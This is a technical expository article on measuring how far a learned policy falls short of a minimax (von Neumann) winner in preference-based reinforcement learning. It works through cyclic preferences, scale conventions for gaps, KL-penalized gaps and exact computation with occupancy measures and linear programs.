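# Estimating how far a learned policy is from optimal in games without a scalar reward

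## Preferences without a reward, and the game they define

In reinforcement learning, a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. The feedback is usually a number, called the reward, and one way of behaving is better than another if it earns more reward on average. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person, or a model standing in for one, instead compares two pieces of behaviour and picks the better one. Engineers train robots, recommender systems and language models this way. But the comparisons can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Then no reward agrees with all of them, and no score measures how good a trained program is. Researchers usually use the program's optimality gap instead, which is the margin by which the strongest possible rival beats it. A gap of zero means that no rival does better. Nobody can compute the gap exactly in large problems,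 so researchers estimate it.

### Policies, trajectories and margins

A *policy* is a rule, possibly a random one, that selects an action in each situation, or state. Running a policy once produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. The simplest policies depend only on the current state. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023), a theoretical study of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), also allows policies that depend on everything that has happened so far in the run. Where a reward exists, the value of a policy is the total reward it collects per run, averaged over the randomness in the policy and its environment.

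A *pairwise preference* puts a judge in the place of the reward. For any two outcomes A and B it gives the probability P(A over B) that the judge prefers A. An outcome can be a whole trajectory or a single moment of one. It is convenient to rescale this probability into a *preference margin*:

M(A, B) = 2 × P(A over B) − 1

The margin runs from −1, where the judge always prefers B, to +1, where the judge always prefers A. A margin of 0.5 means that the judge picks A three times in four. Swapping the two outcomes flips the sign, and any outcome has a margin of zero against itself. We say "A beats B" when M(A, B) is positive. The margin between two policies is the average margin between their trajectories, taken over many pairs in which each policy is run independently.

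Papers use different scales, which matters when comparing their figures. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) uses the definition above. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) subtracts one half from the probability to get a margin, so its numbers are half as large as under the definition above for the same judge. Wang and colleagues use the raw probability.

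### Why no reward fits a circle

A judge who follows the rules of rock-paper-scissors prefers rock to scissors, scissors to paper, and paper to rock. A reward r that agreed with this judge would have to satisfy r(rock) > r(scissors) > r(paper) > r(rock), which is impossible because r(rock) cannot exceed itself. No such reward exists, so more data or a larger model cannot help. Preferences that contain a cycle like this are *nontransitive*.

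An engineer can still fit a reward model to cyclic comparisons, and the model will rank some option first. Swamy and colleagues point out that noise in the training data then determines which one, and that a tiny difference in fitted reward can produce an entirely different policy. Margins can also be incompatible with a reward when the preferences contain no cycle. Colaço Carr and colleagues note that if margins are differences of rewards, M(A, C) must equal M(A, B) + M(B, C). A judge who prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, each by 0.5, ranks the three options consistently but violates this equation.

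### Where circles come from

One source is a judge who weighs several features. In an experiment that he presented in 1952 and published in 1954, the mathematician Kenneth May offered college students three hypothetical marriage partners, ranked as follows.

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Beauty | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| Wealth | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |

Someone who prefers whichever partner is better on two of the three features will choose x over y (intelligence and wealth), y over z (intelligence and beauty), and z over x (beauty and wealth). *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory* (Moscati, 2004) reports that the students saw only one pair at a time and could not declare a tie, and that 17 of the 62 made exactly these circular choices. *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (May, 1954) concludes that in many economic situations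 utility theory cannot reflect people's preferences even approximately.

The sociologist Arnold Rose objected in 1957 that most such circles come from carelessness. He asked 74 students to compare 13 crimes by seriousness, twice, two months apart. He counted 341 circles the first time and 336 the second, but more than 90 percent of the first circles did not recur, and the rest involved crimes that the students had ranked very close together. Carelessness could explain some of May's total, since students who flipped a coin for every pair would produce circles a quarter of the time. It does not explain their direction, because coin flips would send half the circles each way, and Moscati reports that all 17 ran the way the two-out-of-three rule predicts. Psychologists still dispute how often a single person's preferences are truly cyclic. The answer matters less for machine learning, because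 a designer can deliberately write such a rule into the judge. Colaço Carr and colleagues give the example of a judge that compares a robot's behavior on position, speed and stability.

The other source of cycles is pooling, which can produce them even when every individual is consistent. If the rows of May's table are the rankings of three voters, two of the three prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x, so the pooled preference is a cycle with a margin of 1/3 at every step. This is Condorcet's paradox, and it can arise in any dataset that combines the choices of many raters.

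When preferences are pooled, the chance that one option beats all the others depends heavily on the number of options. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) cites strong evidence that most political elections have such a winner, but also simulations with 15 voters in which the chance of one fell from 98 percent with three alternatives to 59 percent with fifty. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) reports the same decline among rules for ranking web search results, compared using simulated users. A reinforcement learning problem usually has far more than fifty policies, so it is unsafe to assume that one of them beats all the rest.

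### Rival notions of a winner

When there is a reward, the best policy is the one with the highest value. Otherwise, "best" needs another definition, and voting theory offers several.

A *Condorcet winner* beats every other option. Nobody objects to it when it exists, but in rock-paper-scissors there is none. A *Copeland winner* beats the largest number of other options, and a *Borda winner* has the highest average margin against an opponent picked uniformly at random. At least one of each always exists. (Swamy and colleagues print a formula for the Copeland winner that adds up margins; that sum is Borda's score.) What both lose under a circle is the assurance that nothing beats the winner. Dudík and colleagues give an example with five options, where each entry is the margin of the row over the column:

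| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.95 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.95 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

Option 4 is the Copeland winner because it beats three others, more than any other option does, and the Borda winner because it has the highest average win rate. Yet the judge prefers option 1 to option 4 three times in four.

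Duplicate options can also change the winner under both rules. If a second, identical rock is added to rock-paper-scissors, paper beats two options while every other option beats one. Paper then becomes the sole winner under both Copeland and Borda, even though the second rock adds no new way to play. This defect is serious for policies because a large policy class may contain many that behave identically.

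The *minimax winner* is a set of probabilities over the options such that a draw from it has an average margin of at least zero against every rival. It need not be a single option. In the five-option example, it puts one third on each of options 1, 2 and 3. That mixture ties with each of its own members, beats option 4 by about 0.03 and beats option 5 by about 0.02. With the duplicated rock, the two rocks share rock's probability of one third.

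These disagreements between the rules may be uncommon. In more than 99.9 percent of the preference tables that Dudík and colleagues sampled from their search data, the minimax winner gave some weight to a Copeland winner. The rules still differ in that the minimax winner keeps its guarantee in every case.

### The game, and why it always has a solution

The name comes from game theory. Two players each submit a policy and the judge compares the results; one player gains the margin and the other loses it. "Game" here means only this contest between two policies. The task itself may have a single agent, such as a robot learning to walk across an empty floor. Wang and colleagues construct the game explicitly by giving each player control of an independent copy of the one-agent task, so only the judge's comparison connects the two runs.

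That a minimax winner always exists follows from John von Neumann's minimax theorem and the symmetry of the contest. Let v be the best average margin that a player can secure while announcing a mixture p first, with the opponent free to answer with any mixture q:

v = max over p of min over q of M(p, q)

The theorem states that the order of announcement makes no difference, so v also equals the min over q of the max over p. Since M(p, q) = −M(q, p), swapping the players shows that this second quantity equals −v. Therefore v = −v, so v is zero, and some mixture secures at least a tie against everything. The argument needs a finite list of options; for suitable infinite classes of policies, Swamy and colleagues use a later extension of the theorem. They also observe that a mixture of policies can be collapsed into one randomized policy, which avoids storing the whole list.

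Players need to randomize because every option in a circle is beaten by another. If a player always chooses the same option, the opponent can always choose the one that beats it, and only a mixture avoids this. The weights in the mixture depend on the sizes of the margins. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, they are one third each. If paper's margin over rock shrinks to 0.5 while the other two margins stay at 1, the weights become 0.4 for rock, 0.4 for paper and 0.2 for scissors, and the mixture still ties with all three on average. If a Condorcet winner exists, it gets all the weight and players no longer need to randomize.

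The mixture is guaranteed to be unbeaten only on average, so a single draw from it can still lose its comparison. Brandl and colleagues concede that risk-averse voters might reject a lottery for a decision taken only once. This objection is weaker for a policy that will run thousands of times. The mixture also tends to involve few options. In over a million of the search-ranking tables, Dudík and colleagues found no winner that put weight on more than five options, and most used one or three.

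In voting theory, Germain Kreweras proposed this idea in 1965, and Peter Fishburn proposed it independently in 1984. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) describes Kreweras's proposal as a majoritarian version, which depends only on who wins each pair and not on the margin. Voting theorists call the result a *maximal lottery*. Dudík and colleagues introduced it to learning from comparisons in 2015 as the *von Neumann winner*. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) uses the same rule to evaluate AI agents.

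Brandl and colleagues give the strongest argument for choosing maximal lotteries over other rules. They show that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule with two properties, and that no deterministic rule has both. The first is that if two separate groups of voters accept the same lottery, the merged group accepts it too. The second is that adding variants of one option leaves the probabilities of the others unchanged, and the variants share that option's probability in the proportions they would receive if they were the only options. The first property is useful to an engineer who merges preference datasets, and the second to one whose policies include near-copies of one another.

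There is usually only one maximal lottery. According to *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021), tables of margins that allow more than one are negligibly rare, and an odd number of voters with strict preferences always yields exactly one. The maximal lottery may not be unique when the alternatives are policies, because two policies that differ only in states they never reach produce the same trajectories and score the same against every opponent.

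### When a reward does exist

When preferences come from a reward, the minimax winners should be the reward-optimal policies. They are if the margin is the difference of rewards, M(A, B) = r(A) − r(B), with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The average margin between two policies is then the value of the first minus the value of the second, which is at least zero against every rival exactly when the first policy has the highest value.

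The condition fails for the most common model of human choice. In the Bradley-Terry model, the judge prefers A to B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a safe policy always earns 0, while a risky one earns 10 with probability 0.4 and −3 otherwise. The risky policy has the higher value, 2.2, but the judge prefers it only about 43 percent of the time, because the judge favors a lead of 3 almost as reliably as a lead of 10. The risky policy's margin is −0.14, so the safe policy is the minimax winner of the two.

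The example contradicts Swamy and colleagues' unqualified claim that the minimax winner is optimal for any reward that explains the preferences. Wang and colleagues restrict the claim to tasks with deterministic transitions, where the same actions always lead to the same states. For Bradley-Terry data, Colaço Carr and colleagues propose fixing the mismatch by fitting the margin M so that σ(M) matches the observed choice probabilities. Under ideal conditions, the fitted margin equals the difference of rewards, and the two notions of "best" agree.

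## What the optimality gap measures

A minimax winner always exists, but training rarely produces one exactly. The optimality gap measures how far a policy falls short of a minimax winner, in the same units as the judge's preferences.

### Definition and a worked example

Let M(π′, π) be the average margin of a rival π′ over a policy π. Then

gap(π) = max over π′ of M(π′, π)

The rival that reaches the maximum is a *best response* to π.

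The gap is never negative, because the rivals include π itself. Swapping the two sides flips the sign of a margin, so π has a margin of zero over itself, and the maximum is at least zero. If the gap is zero, no rival has a positive margin over π, so π has a margin of at least zero against every rival, which is the definition of a minimax winner. The same steps in reverse show that every minimax winner has a gap of zero.

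The proof relies on the margin changing sign when the two policies are swapped. A judge who favors whichever item comes first would violate this condition and give a policy a nonzero margin over itself. Showing the judge each pair in both orders and averaging the results restores the condition.

Swamy and colleagues test their training method on a family of three-option problems with known solutions. Each problem pools three groups of raters, and each group has an opinion about only one pair of options. Suppose that 50 percent of the raters prefer option 2 to option 3, 30 percent prefer 3 to 1, and 20 percent prefer 1 to 2. The margins of the row over the column are then:

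| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0 |

In general, the rows are (0, c, −b), (−c, 0, a) and (b, −a, 0), and the minimax winner plays the three options in the proportions a : b : c. Here a = 0.5, b = 0.3 and c = 0.2, so the winner is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Each option's weight equals the share of raters who have no opinion about it.

For any policy (p₁, p₂, p₃), the margins of the three options over it are

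- option 1: 0.2p₂ − 0.3p₃
- option 2: 0.5p₃ − 0.2p₁
- option 3: 0.3p₁ − 0.5p₂

The gap is the largest of these margins. There is no need to check mixed rivals separately, because the margin of a mixture is a weighted average of the margins of its parts and so cannot exceed the largest of them.

| Policy | Margin of option 1 | Margin of option 2 | Margin of option 3 | Gap | Best rival's win rate |
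|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Uniform | −0.03 | 0.10 | −0.07 | 0.1 | 55% |
| Always option 1 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 65% |
| Always option 2 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 60% |
| Always option 3 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 75% |

The last column follows from defining the margin as 2P − 1. If the gap is g, the judge prefers the best rival with probability (1 + g)/2, so a gap of 1 means that some rival wins every comparison.

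If the margins are differences of rewards, the best response is the reward-optimal policy, and the gap is the value π loses by not being optimal. Colaço Carr and colleagues therefore track the reward earned per run on eleven simulated-robot tasks with known rewards.

### Other names and the factors of two

Much of the literature reports a *duality gap* instead. This is the sum of what each of two players could gain by switching to a best response while the other stays put. If both players use π, each can gain gap(π), so the duality gap is twice the optimality gap in the same units:

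max over π′ of M(π′, π) − min over π″ of M(π, π″) = 2 × gap(π)

Research on board and card games uses two more names, *NashConv* and *exploitability*. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) study games in which the two seats may differ, as in poker. For each player they compute a shortfall, which is the value that optimal play would secure minus what the player's policy earns against a best response. NashConv is the sum of the shortfalls, and exploitability is that sum divided by the number of players. One agent they trained on Leduc poker, a simplified form of the game, has a NashConv of 4.78 and so an exploitability of 2.39. In a preference game the seats are identical and each shortfall equals gap(π), so NashConv is the duality gap and exploitability is the optimality gap.

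The scale of the preferences can bring in another factor of two. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, subtract one half from each probability, which halves every margin, and then report a duality gap, which doubles it again. Their figure therefore equals gap(π) as defined above. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, leave the probabilities as they are and arrive at the same number, because the one half cancels in the subtraction. For the uniform policy in the example, the possible figures are:

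| Scale of preferences | Best rival's score | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2P − 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| P − 1/2 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| P | 0.55 | 0.10 |

The scale can change within a paper. Colaço Carr and colleagues define margins as P − 1/2, but their code for two tasks with cyclic preferences returns margins from −1 to 1, so gaps on those tasks are on the full scale. Swamy and colleagues use the full scale throughout but define an "ε-approximate" minimax winner by the duality gap. A 0.1-approximate winner therefore has an optimality gap of at most 0.05, and no rival beats it more than 52.5 percent of the time. The safest way to compare papers is to convert every figure to the best rival's win rate.

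### Gap and distance from the solution

A policy can have a smaller gap than another policy and still be farther from the minimax winner. A common measure of distance between two randomized policies is *total variation*, the amount of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. Always playing option 2 is farther from the winner (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) than always playing option 1, at distance 0.7 compared with 0.5, but its gap is smaller, at 0.2 compared with 0.3.

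The gap depends on the direction of an error as well as its size. Moving 0.1 of probability from option 1 to option 2 turns the winner into (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), which has a gap of 0.02. Moving 0.1 the other way gives (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), which has a gap of 0.08. The second policy plays option 1, which loses to option 3, more often, and option 2, which beats option 3 by 0.5, less often. A rival that always plays option 3 gains from both changes. For every policy in this example, the gap is between 0.2 and 0.8 times the policy's distance from the winner.

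The relationship between distance and gap has one direction that holds in general, which is that a policy within distance d of a winner has a gap of at most 2d. This follows because no rival has a positive margin over the winner, and moving an amount d of probability changes any rival's margin by at most 2d.

How far a policy with a small gap can be from a solution depends on the game. If the raters in the example became nearly indifferent and every margin shrank to a tenth of its size, the winner and all the distances would stay the same. The gap of always playing option 3 would fall from 0.5 to 0.05, although this policy is still 0.8 away from the winner. Chen and colleagues describe this dependence with a constant for each game. They divide the largest margin by which any option beats or loses to a policy by the policy's distance from a solution, and the constant is the smallest value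 this ratio takes. They prove that the constant is positive when some solution gives weight to every option. But it can be arbitrarily small, so nobody can turn a gap into a distance without knowing the game.

Measuring distance also requires knowing the solution. Swamy and colleagues could measure it in their three-option problems, but they say computing the exact winner is infeasible for a simulated four-legged robot. When there are several winners, distance depends on which one is chosen, whereas the gap is zero at all of them. The gap is more relevant for a user who wants assurance that no alternative is clearly better.

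### Which rivals count

The definition takes a maximum over a set of rivals, and removing rivals can lower that maximum but never raise it. Suppose an evaluator of the three-option example overlooks option 2. Always playing option 3 then beats or ties with every remaining rival, so its measured gap is 0 instead of 0.5. The uniform policy's best remaining rival is option 1, with a margin of −0.03. The best rival's margin can be negative only when the set of rivals excludes the evaluated policy itself.

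In tasks with several steps, the set of rivals also depends on how much a policy may remember. For example, suppose a task has one state and two steps, and a policy picks left or right at each step. The judge always prefers a trajectory with exactly one right turn to any other, and is otherwise indifferent. The evaluated policy always turns left. A rival that sees only the current state must use the same probability q of turning right at both steps. It makes exactly one right turn with probability 2q(1 − q), which is at most 0.5, so the gap against such rivals is 0.5. A rival that remembers its first move can turn right and then left every time, which raises the gap to 1.

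Realistic judges can favor behavior that changes partway through a run. In one experiment, Swamy and colleagues ask for as much reward as possible over a whole run, provided that the reward in the last quarter stays below a limit. Their convergence guarantee for tasks with many steps covers policies that use the full history, but the networks they train take only the current state as input. Colaço Carr and colleagues object that the theory does not justify this substitution.

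Colaço Carr and colleagues avoid this problem in their own setting, the *Markov decision contest*, where the judge compares single state-action pairs instead of trajectories. The margin between two policies then depends only on their *occupancy measures*, the long-run share of time that each spends on each pair. They prove that a stationary policy, which applies the same state-based rule at every step, can reproduce any occupancy measure that a history-dependent policy can achieve, so it is enough to consider stationary rivals. The proof assumes that the environment is *unichain*, which roughly means that under any fixed rule for choosing actions, the system settles into the same recurring set of states wherever it starts. The proof also excludes policies whose long-run shares don't converge.

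Work on language models restricts the rival policies differently. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes the maximum over a class of policies that can produce the same responses as a reference model, and its theory assumes that the class is finite. Even a very good response can't increase the measured gap if the reference model never gives it.

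### Whole trajectories or single moments

Wang and colleagues and Swamy and colleagues define the margin between policies by comparing complete trajectories. In a Markov decision contest, the gap is instead

max over π′ of Σ x′(s, a) · x(t, b) · M((s, a), (t, b))

where x′ and x are the occupancy measures of the rival and the evaluated policy, and the sum covers all pairs of state-action pairs. This amounts to drawing one random moment from each policy's behavior and asking the judge which moment is better.

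The two definitions can rank the same policies in opposite orders. Suppose each run has five steps and each step earns a score. Policy X scores 1 at every step. Policy Y scores 0 at three steps and 10 at the other two. A judge who prefers the higher total always chooses Y, by 20 to 5. A judge who compares random moments and prefers the higher score chooses X three times in five. If X and Y are the only policies available, the first judge's choices give X a gap of 1 and Y a gap of 0, while the second judge's give X a gap of 0 and Y a gap of 0.2. The rankings conflict because both judges report only which policy wins, not by how much. If the margins were differences in score, both would favor Y.

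The better level depends on the goal. Comparing trajectories can express requirements about order and timing, such as the limit on reward in the last quarter, which comparing moments can express only if the designer adds the relevant history to the state. But comparing moments allows tasks with no fixed end, and an exact solution takes time polynomial in the number of states and actions. Colaço Carr and colleagues also cite earlier work that compares only the final states of two runs, and work that compares each action together with the history before it.

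The choice of level also affects comparisons between algorithms. Swamy and colleagues gave their simulated robot a circular preference over its angle from the starting point at the end of a run. Colaço Carr and colleagues apply a similar preference to a robot arm at every moment of the run. They use the resulting gap to score their own algorithm and that of Swamy and colleagues, which was built for comparisons of whole trajectories and spreads its feedback evenly over all the steps of a run. They also varied the number of steps over which the feedback is averaged, and longer averaging made performance worse in most environments. This is good evidence for step-by-step feedback when the goal is defined step by step, but it is little evidence about goals that concern whole trajectories.

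### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

Developers of language models usually want a model to win comparisons without drifting far from a *reference policy*, typically the model as it stood before preference training. They add a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. KL(π, ref) is the average, over responses y drawn from π, of log(π(y)/ref(y)). It is zero when the two policies are identical and infinite if π produces a response that the reference never gives. With a penalty of strength λ, the gap becomes

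penalized gap(π) = max over π′ of [M(π′, π) − λ KL(π′, ref)] + λ KL(π, ref)

Zhou and colleagues and Nan and colleagues write the penalty with a coefficient β next to raw probabilities, so λ = 2β on the scale used here. The penalized gap is zero only at the solution of the penalized game. There, the probability of each response is proportional to

ref(y) × exp(M(y, π)/λ)

so the solution takes the reference and shifts weight towards the responses that do well against the solution itself.

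A policy with zero penalized gap can still lose to a rival. In the three-option example with a uniform reference and λ = 0.1, the penalized solution is about (0.43, 0.38, 0.19). Its ordinary gap is 0.02 because option 1 beats it by that margin. With λ = 1, the solution stays near the reference at about (0.33, 0.36, 0.31), and its ordinary gap is about 0.09. Conversely, the true minimax winner has an ordinary gap of 0 but a penalized gap of about 0.007 at λ = 0.1.

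The discrepancy can be much larger when the reference rarely produces the best response. Suppose the only responses are A and B, the judge always prefers B, and the reference gives B one time in a million. With λ = 0.1, the penalized solution gives B about 2 percent of the time. Its penalized gap is zero, but a rival that always answers B has a margin of 0.98 over it.

A short calculation shows how far this can go. If the penalized gap of π is zero, then for every response y

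M(y, π) ≤ λ log(1/ref(y))

For a uniform reference over n responses, the ordinary gap is therefore at most λ log n. Zhou and colleagues use a uniform reference to guarantee an ordinary duality gap of at most ε, on their scale, after enough exact training steps. They set β = ε/(4 log n), which limits the penalty's contribution to ε/2 and leaves the other ε/2 for error from incomplete training. But a real language model is far from uniform. For a response with a reference probability of one in a million and λ = 0.1, the bound is 1.38, which is uninformative because no margin can exceed 1.

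Shrinking β reduces the discrepancy but can make training harder. Nan and colleagues construct a problem on which, with high probability, a standard iterative method makes no real progress until the number of samples approaches the order of e^(1/(4β)). That factor is about 150 at β = 0.05 and about 70 billion at β = 0.01. They also give a method that avoids this exponential growth by searching for informative rivals.

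Which gap to report depends on what the penalty is for. If staying near the reference is part of the goal, for example because it keeps the text fluent, the penalized gap is the right measure. If the penalty is only meant to stabilize training, it biases the result, and Chen and colleagues develop an analysis without a penalty for this reason. Readers of convergence plots need to know which gap is plotted. In their simulations, Zhou and colleagues plot the penalized gap down to one millionth, which shows that an algorithm has solved the penalized game but not how well its policy would do against an unpenalized rival.

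### What the gap leaves out

The gap measures a policy by its worst matchup, so it can disagree with direct comparisons. In the three-option example, the judge prefers option 1 to option 2 six times in ten, yet option 1 has the larger gap. Option 3 has an even larger gap, yet it beats option 1. Some disagreement is unavoidable because the gap, like a reward, gives each policy a single number.

Policies with equal gaps can also differ. The uniform policy and the policy (0, 0.8, 0.2) both have a gap of 0.1. Only option 2 beats the uniform policy, while options 1 and 2 both beat (0, 0.8, 0.2). Yet (0, 0.8, 0.2) beats the uniform policy by about 0.07 when the two are compared directly. An average win rate against fixed rivals would show some of these differences, but it measures something else and depends on the choice of rivals.

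The gap is least informative when it is large. Timbers and colleagues compare a chess program that always resigns with a strong one that loses to one particularly clever line of play. For each program, some opponent wins every time, so both have the maximum exploitability, even though almost any human player would beat the program that resigns and lose to the strong one. They propose also measuring how hard it is to find a winning opponent, for instance by how much training an opponent needs before it starts to win.

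## Computing the gap exactly in small problems

The optimality gap is a maximum over all possible rival policies, and even a tiny problem has infinitely many of them because a rival can randomize in any proportions. But the evaluated policy stays fixed during the search, so finding the best rival is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a reward. If the states fit in a table, textbook methods can solve this problem exactly.

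### Finding the best response with a reward

Suppose that the judge compares single moments, and let x(t, b) be the share of time that the evaluated policy π spends taking action b in state t. For each state-action pair (s, a), define

c(s, a) = Σ x(t, b) · M((s, a), (t, b))

where the sum covers all pairs (t, b). This is the average margin of (s, a) over a random moment of π's behavior. A rival π′ with occupancy measure x′ then has a margin over π of

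M(π′, π) = Σ x′(s, a) · c(s, a)

which is what π′ would earn per step if c were a reward. The best response is the policy that earns the most, and the gap is the amount it earns.

One example has three rooms in a ring. An agent can *move* to the next room (1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 1) or *wait*, which keeps it in the same room with probability 1/2 and otherwise takes it to the next one. The judge always prefers room 1 to room 2, room 2 to room 3, and room 3 to room 1, and ignores the actions.

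The evaluated policy waits in room 1 and moves in the other two. Each visit to room 1 lasts two steps on average and each visit to another room lasts one, so the policy spends 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 of its time in the three rooms. The rewards are

- room 1: 1/4 − 1/4 = 0
- room 2: 1/4 − 1/2 = −1/4
- room 3: 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4

The evaluated policy itself earns 0 − 1/16 + 1/16 = 0. Every policy earns zero against itself, so this sum checks the arithmetic.

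Room 3 has the highest reward, but an agent that leaves it must pass through rooms 1 and 2 to return. A rival that waits only in room 3 spends 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 of its time in the three rooms and earns −1/16 + 1/8 = 1/16. Colaço Carr and colleagues cite a standard theorem that such reward problems always have a deterministic solution, so only the eight ways of assigning "move" or "wait" to the rooms need checking. The second-best rival waits in rooms 1 and 3 and earns 1/20. The gap is therefore 1/16, so the judge prefers the best rival about 53 percent of the time, counting ties as half.

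The reward c is specific to the evaluated policy and cannot rank policies in general. Waiting only in room 3 beats waiting only in room 1, which beats waiting only in room 2, which beats waiting only in room 3, each by 1/16. A policy that always moves spends equal time in every room, so c is zero everywhere and no rival beats it. This minimax winner is deterministic, unlike the one in rock-paper-scissors, because the policy mixes the rooms over time and the judge sees a random moment of the run.

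Timbers and colleagues use the same reduction for board and card games, where fixing one player's policy leaves the other with a single-agent problem. There, the fixed player's moves also affect which positions the other player reaches. In a preference game the two runs never interact, so π affects the rival's reward but not its transitions.

If the judge compares whole trajectories, the reward is the finished trajectory's average margin over the trajectories of π. This reward comes only at the end and can depend on everything that happened earlier, so the table has to list histories instead of states. In the ring, each step has three possible outcomes (move, wait and stay, wait and advance), so there are about 3.5 billion histories after 20 steps. The table can be much smaller if the judge uses only a summary of the trajectory. For example, if only the number of steps in each room matters,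 the table needs just those counts and the current room, which have fewer than 700 combinations after 20 steps.

### Why stationary rivals are enough

The eight policies in the ring example are all stationary, so the calculation must also rule out a better rival that uses memory. Colaço Carr and colleagues showed that memory gives no advantage in a unichain Markov decision contest with finitely many states and actions, which rules out such a rival. Their result follows from a property of occupancy measures.

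Every occupancy measure satisfies a balance condition. In the long run, an agent enters each state as often as it leaves it, so for every state s′

Σ x(s′, a′) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · x(s, a)

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The left side sums over the actions a′ and the right side over all pairs (s, a). This holds however much memory the policy uses.

Any set of shares x that satisfies the condition defines a stationary policy, which chooses action a in state s with probability x(s, a) / Σ x(s, a′). If the agent's state and action are distributed according to x at one step, they are distributed according to x at the next. If the policy has only one such steady distribution, its occupancy measure is x. Any rival with memory therefore has a stationary counterpart with the same occupancy measure and the same margin over π.

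The unichain condition guarantees only one steady distribution. It requires every deterministic stationary policy to have a single *recurrent class*, a group of states that the agent keeps revisiting and never leaves. Any other states must be transient, meaning the agent eventually leaves them for good. The ring satisfies this condition because the agent always comes back to every room.

The ring would violate the condition if "wait" always kept the agent in place. A policy that waited everywhere would then have three recurrent classes, one for each room. An agent starting in room 1 could toss a coin to decide whether to move once, then wait forever. On average, it would spend half its time in room 1 and half in room 2. No stationary policy could reproduce these shares exactly. If it never left room 1, the agent would stay there, and if it sometimes left room 1 but never left room 2, the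 agent would end up in room 2 for good. If it sometimes left both rooms, the agent would also spend time in room 3.

As a simple fix, Colaço Carr and colleagues suggest giving every step a small probability of restarting from the initial distribution. This changes the task slightly, so the computed gap is for the modified task. The restarts also break up fixed cycles, such as always moving around the ring. The guarantee for Hedged Policy Iteration, their self-play algorithm, needs this, but the exact calculation doesn't, because shares of time converge even in a cycle.

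The formula for the stationary policy also shows how to average two policies. Suppose an engineer wants a policy whose occupancy measure is halfway between those of two others, one that waits only in room 1 and one that always moves. Averaged over these two policies, the share of all time spent in room 1 is 5/12, and the share spent waiting there is 1/4. The new policy must therefore wait in room 1 with probability (1/4)/(5/12) = 3/5. Averaging the two policies' probabilities of waiting in room 1 would give 1/2 and produce a different occupancy measure.

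### Upper bounds on the gap

Any rival's margin is a lower bound on the gap, because the best response does at least as well. An upper bound must hold for every rival. The simplest is the largest value of c, since a rival's margin is a weighted average of the values of c. In the ring this bound is 1/4, four times the true gap. It would be exact if a rival could stay in room 3 forever, but in the ring it can spend at most half its time there.

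A tighter bound takes the transitions into account. Assign any number h(s) to each state, and consider the expected change in h at each step, E[h(next state)] − h(s). Over a long run, these changes add up to the difference between the last value of h and the first. That difference is bounded, so the average change per step tends to zero for every rival. Adding the expected change to c therefore leaves every rival's average reward unchanged, and

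gap(π) ≤ max over (s, a) of [c(s, a) + E[h(next state)] − h(s)]

Setting h to zero gives the simple bound again. In the ring, the values h = (0, 1/16, 3/8) give a much better one:

| Room and action | c | Expected change in h | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, move | 0 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| 1, wait | 0 | 1/32 | 1/32 |
| 2, move | −1/4 | 5/16 | 1/16 |
| 2, wait | −1/4 | 5/32 | −3/32 |
| 3, move | 1/4 | −3/8 | −1/8 |
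| 3, wait | 1/4 | −3/16 | 1/16 |

The largest sum is 1/16. No rival can do better than that, and waiting only in room 3 achieves it, so the gap is exactly 1/16.

These values of h come from the best response. For each of its three actions (move, move, wait), the sum must equal the gap, which gives three equations for h once h is set to zero in room 1. The resulting h measures how much a head start in each room is worth to the rival, and room 3 is worth 3/8 more than room 1. A rough guess for h can still help. For example, h = (0, 0, 1/4) gives a bound of 1/8, half of the simple bound.

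The best choice of h makes the bound exact. Minimizing the bound over h is a *linear program*, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, and it is the dual of the program that maximizes the rival's reward. By the duality theorem for linear programs, the two have the same optimal value. For a fixed policy, the dual has only |S| + 1 variables, one for each of the |S| states and one for the bound. It has one constraint for each state-action pair. Anyone given the best response and the optimal h can verify the gap without repeating the optimization.

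### A linear program for the minimax winner

The same bound leads to a method for finding a minimax winner. For a fixed policy, c is a known list of numbers. If the policy's occupancy measure x becomes a variable too, c is still a linear function of x, so the whole problem remains a linear program:

minimize κ over x, h and κ, subject to

- Σ x(t, b) · M((s, a), (t, b)) + E[h(next state)] − h(s) ≤ κ for every pair (s, a)
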